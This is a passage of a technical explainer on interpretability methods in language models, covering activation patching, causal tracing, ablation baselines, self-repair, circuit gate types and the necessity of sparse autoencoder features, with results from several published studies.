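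Path patching gives more detail by letting a patch reach only one chosen later component. In the Nobel example, restoring the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough. Corrupting connections instead shows that those two must stay clean, and so must the one from the head to the neuron. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that restoring finds a cross-section of the mechanism, while corrupting finds all of it.

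### Causal tracing: single states and windows of layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, popularised restoring components under the name causal tracing. They wanted to know where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, stores facts such as the Space Needle's location in Seattle. They took 1,000 statements that the model completed correctly and added random noise to its representation of the subject's name. This cut the average probability of the correct word from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. They then restored internal states to their noise-free values and measured how much the probability recovered.

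The most surprising result came from restoring the model's hidden state at just the last token of the subject's name. Doing this at layer 15 brought back 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points lost, a recovery of about 0.47. (An appendix to the paper gives a smaller gain of about 6.5 points.) But each layer adds its attention and MLP outputs to the hidden state it receives, so the state at layer 15 holds the sum of everything earlier layers added at that token, not just a single component's output.

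Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer generally had a negligible effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at once. The best window of MLP layers recovered 6.6 points at the last subject token, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers carries the result to the end of the prompt.

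Zhang and Nanda later tested whether a window's effect exceeds the sum of its layers' separate effects. In the same model and with the same kind of noise, the peak effect of restoring layers jointly was 1.40 times the peak of the summed single-layer effects for three-layer windows, 1.75 times for five-layer windows and 1.59 times for ten-layer windows. Small separate effects thus account for roughly 63 percent of the ten-layer peak, and the rest appears only when the layers are restored together. Zhang and Nanda suggest that the layers may jointly perform a computation that none can do alone, or that restoring all of them may stop corrupted information from flowing between them. Input features have no equivalent of the second effect. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first and interpreting a window's score as a joint effect that can't be attributed to any one layer.

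Meng and colleagues also restored a hidden state at a subject token while freezing that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then had almost no effect, while restoring those in higher layers worked nearly as well as before. Freezing attention instead produced no such change. The early states therefore matter mainly because later MLPs process them, which the ordinary restoration scores could not have shown.

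### What replaces the activation

The result also depends on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared adding random noise with swapping the subject for a similar one, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. The peak in the middle MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped subjects, where it was no longer prominent.

Part of the reason may be that noise disrupts the model more generally. In a second test, on a task called indirect object identification, GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had identified the attention heads responsible, including "name movers" that copy the right name to the output. On clean prompts, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. With noise, they attended almost equally to the two names,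 at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that steer the name movers recovered 1.04 of the logit difference after a name swap but only 0.49 after noise.

The choice of words to corrupt also affects the result. Zhang and Nanda detected at most one of the three name movers when they corrupted the second "John", but they detected all three with almost every version of the method when they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary".

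The outcome measure can also hide components. Some heads lower the correct answer's logit, so restoring them gives a negative score. In the corrupted runs with swapped names, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so a harmful head could lower it by no more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda missed one such head when they used probability. They prefer the logit difference partly because it has no such floor. However, Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patch that only damages the model can raise the logit difference by lowering the wrong answer's logit, which looks like a recovery.

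Instead of using a second prompt, some researchers set an activation to zero (zero ablation) or to its average over a data set (mean ablation). Both methods score a component by the effect of removing it while all the others remain. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for most activations, but they generally recommend a second prompt.

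Setting an attention head to zero can make it seem important when setting it to its mean does not. One small, unreviewed forum report describes a search for the head that drives a unit in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The unit responds when a word or phrase occurs for a second time. Setting one head to zero cut the unit's activity by 57 percent, which suggested that the head drove the unit. Setting the same head to its mean raised the activity by 7 percent, and no other head tested lowered it either. The report covers only one unit, and the effect sizes come from a single run, so it doesn't show how common such differences are.

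### Later layers can compensate for a missing component

Unlike a data set, a network can also react to damage. A head that contributes little on intact text can become active when another head fails. In the task with John and Mary, for example, backup name movers take over when a researcher disables the main ones.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues reported this as a general pattern in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), where removing one attention layer made another compensate. They were surprised because it occurred even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and could teach it to keep backups. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the compensation made up for about 70 percent of the lost effect.

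Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the correct token's logit, and later components make up 0.7 of that when the head is removed. Restoring the head when all the other components are already present then gives it a score of 0.3. If the researcher holds the later components fixed, the head scores 1.0. The researcher can use the first score to judge whether the model can do without the head, and the second to measure what the head contributes to an undamaged run.

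*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) used a million tokens of text to compare each Pythia-1B head's direct effect on the correct token's logit with the drop in that logit after the head was removed. For many heads in later layers, the direct effect was larger than the drop, so the model had compensated for part of the removal. This was also true of heads in the last layer. No attention or MLP layer follows these heads, so the compensation must come from the final rescaling of the model's state before it becomes logits, not from a backup component.

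### AND, OR and additive gates in circuits

A circuit is a set of components, and of connections between them, that accounts for a model's behaviour on one task. Researchers usually judge it by two tests, which correspond to testing whether a set of features is sufficient and whether it is necessary. To test faithfulness, they corrupt everything outside the circuit and check that the behaviour survives. To test completeness, they corrupt only the circuit and check that the behaviour disappears.

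Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, show that a circuit can pass one test and fail the other. They divide connections into AND gates, OR gates and "adders", whose inputs each contribute a separate amount. One of their examples has an AND gate with inputs A1 and A2 and an OR gate with inputs A3 and A4. If each gate supplies half of the recovery, three possible circuits give these results:

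| Circuit | Recovery with only the circuit clean | Recovery with only the circuit corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A1, A3, A4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All four | 1 | 0 |

The first circuit is faithful but incomplete, because A4 can replace A3. The second is complete but unfaithful, because A1 does nothing without A2. In general, a faithful circuit needs only one input from each OR gate, and a complete circuit needs only one from each AND gate.

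Most automatic methods for finding circuits copy corrupted activations into the clean run, so they tend to miss parts of OR gates. A greedy search tests the connections one by one and permanently corrupts those that seem not to matter. If it tests A3 first, the answer doesn't change because A4 is still clean, so the search discards A3. Corrupting A4 then changes the answer, so the search keeps A4. If it had tested A4 first, it would have kept A3 instead. A method that uses gradients to estimate each connection's score while all the others are intact finds neither.

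Chen, Yang and colleagues therefore search both by corrupting the clean run and by restoring the corrupted one. They classify connections found only by corrupting as AND, those found only by restoring as OR, and those found both ways as additive. The two circuits must be similar in size, because a larger one would include additive connections that the smaller one left out, and these would be misclassified. The researchers give both circuits the same number of connections, which is an assumption about where the cut-offs should be.

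They first checked the sorting on GPT-2 small and the John and Mary task by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing two connections changed the output about as much as removing one for AND gates, but much more for additive gates. Removing one OR connection changed little, although this partly follows from the sorting, which puts a connection in the OR group because corrupting it seemed not to matter.

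They then compared one-directional and two-directional circuits with between 100 and 5,000 connections. They used three tasks: the one with John and Mary, one about plausible end dates for wars, and one about matching a pronoun to its subject. Removing a two-directional circuit damaged the behaviour noticeably more than removing a one-directional circuit of the same size, so the two-directional circuits were more complete. The two kinds were about equally faithful, but circuits found only by restoring were less faithful.

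The two-directional circuits were also more stable. For each kind, the researchers generated 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted how many connections differed between each pair. On the task with John and Mary, with 1,000 connections per circuit, the one-directional circuits differed from each other by 21.8 more connections than the two-directional ones for the greedy search, 89.6 more for a method that learns which connections to keep, and 4.7 more for the gradient method. We would expect this if the one-directional searches often choose arbitrarily among interchangeable connections. The gradient method has less variation to remove because it misses OR gates entirely.

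The gates also fit the heads' functions. In the John-and-Mary circuit, OR gates almost always combined heads with the same function, such as backups, while AND gates typically combined heads with different functions. But all the tests used one small model from 2019, and Chen, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to demonstrate a practical advantage over existing circuits when faithfulness is equal.

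### Sparse autoencoder features

A single activation often mixes several pieces of information. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Interpretability researchers call each direction a feature, using the word more loosely.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested such dictionaries on GPT-2 small and the task with John and Mary. To test sufficiency, they replaced activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much performance fell. To test necessity, they removed the reconstruction, leaving the average activation plus what the autoencoder did not capture, and compared the performance drop with that from mean ablation. If the leftover part carries the same information as the reconstruction,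 a dictionary can do well on the first test and badly on the second.

Both tests treat the dictionary's features as one group, so they don't show what any single feature contributes. To find out, Makelov and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by editing a few features at a time. Autoencoders trained on the task's own sentences needed fewer edits than those trained on general text, but both did worse than dictionaries the researchers built from labels for the names and their positions.

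In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested features by removing one and leaving all the others in place. They chose features that respond to a single word and its variants, so that it was clear which output each feature should affect. Wherever a feature was active, they subtracted its contribution from the model's state and measured the change in the logit of its word. They compared this with the effect of removing random features of similar strength. Setting a sparse feature to zero is less artificial than setting an attention head to zero, because the feature is already inactive on most text.

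The logit fell significantly more than in the comparison group in 178 of 208 layers, across five models and three autoencoder families. But the typical effect was small. Common nouns made up about half of the features, and removing one of these features lowered the logit by an average of 0.063, compared with 0.522 for numbers.

The effect also depended on the layer. In Gemma-2-2B, removing a feature in the last quarter of the layers lowered the final logit 13 to 30 times as much as removing one in the first quarter. But across the Gemma models in this comparison, early removals caused 4 to 16 times as much total change in the layers that followed as late ones did. An early feature can therefore have a low score even if removing it disturbs the rest of the network.

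Cho and colleagues also removed the word's feature and checked how well the model's state at the same layer still indicated the word. They measured the share of features for which the word's rank among all possible tokens stayed within twice its earlier value. They call this share "recovery", although nothing is restored. Later components cannot affect a check at the same layer, so a high share means that other parts of the state already carried the information.

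| Model | Autoencoder family | Share of features with little change in rank |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 70.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 95.5% |

Cho and colleagues conclude that the same word's feature can be essential in one family of autoencoders and redundant in another, even on the same base model. Their results support this only in part. They tested LlamaScope on two models and the other families on different ones, so its high shares could come from the models instead of the autoencoders. Comparisons within one model are more informative, but the results are mixed, with the two families far apart on Gemma-3-1B and nearly equal on Gemma-2-2B. A researcher who switches to another autoencoder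 should therefore repeat the removal tests, as Cho and colleagues recommend. They did not restore each feature on its own in a corrupted run, which would help distinguish a feature that has substitutes from one that contributes little under any baseline.
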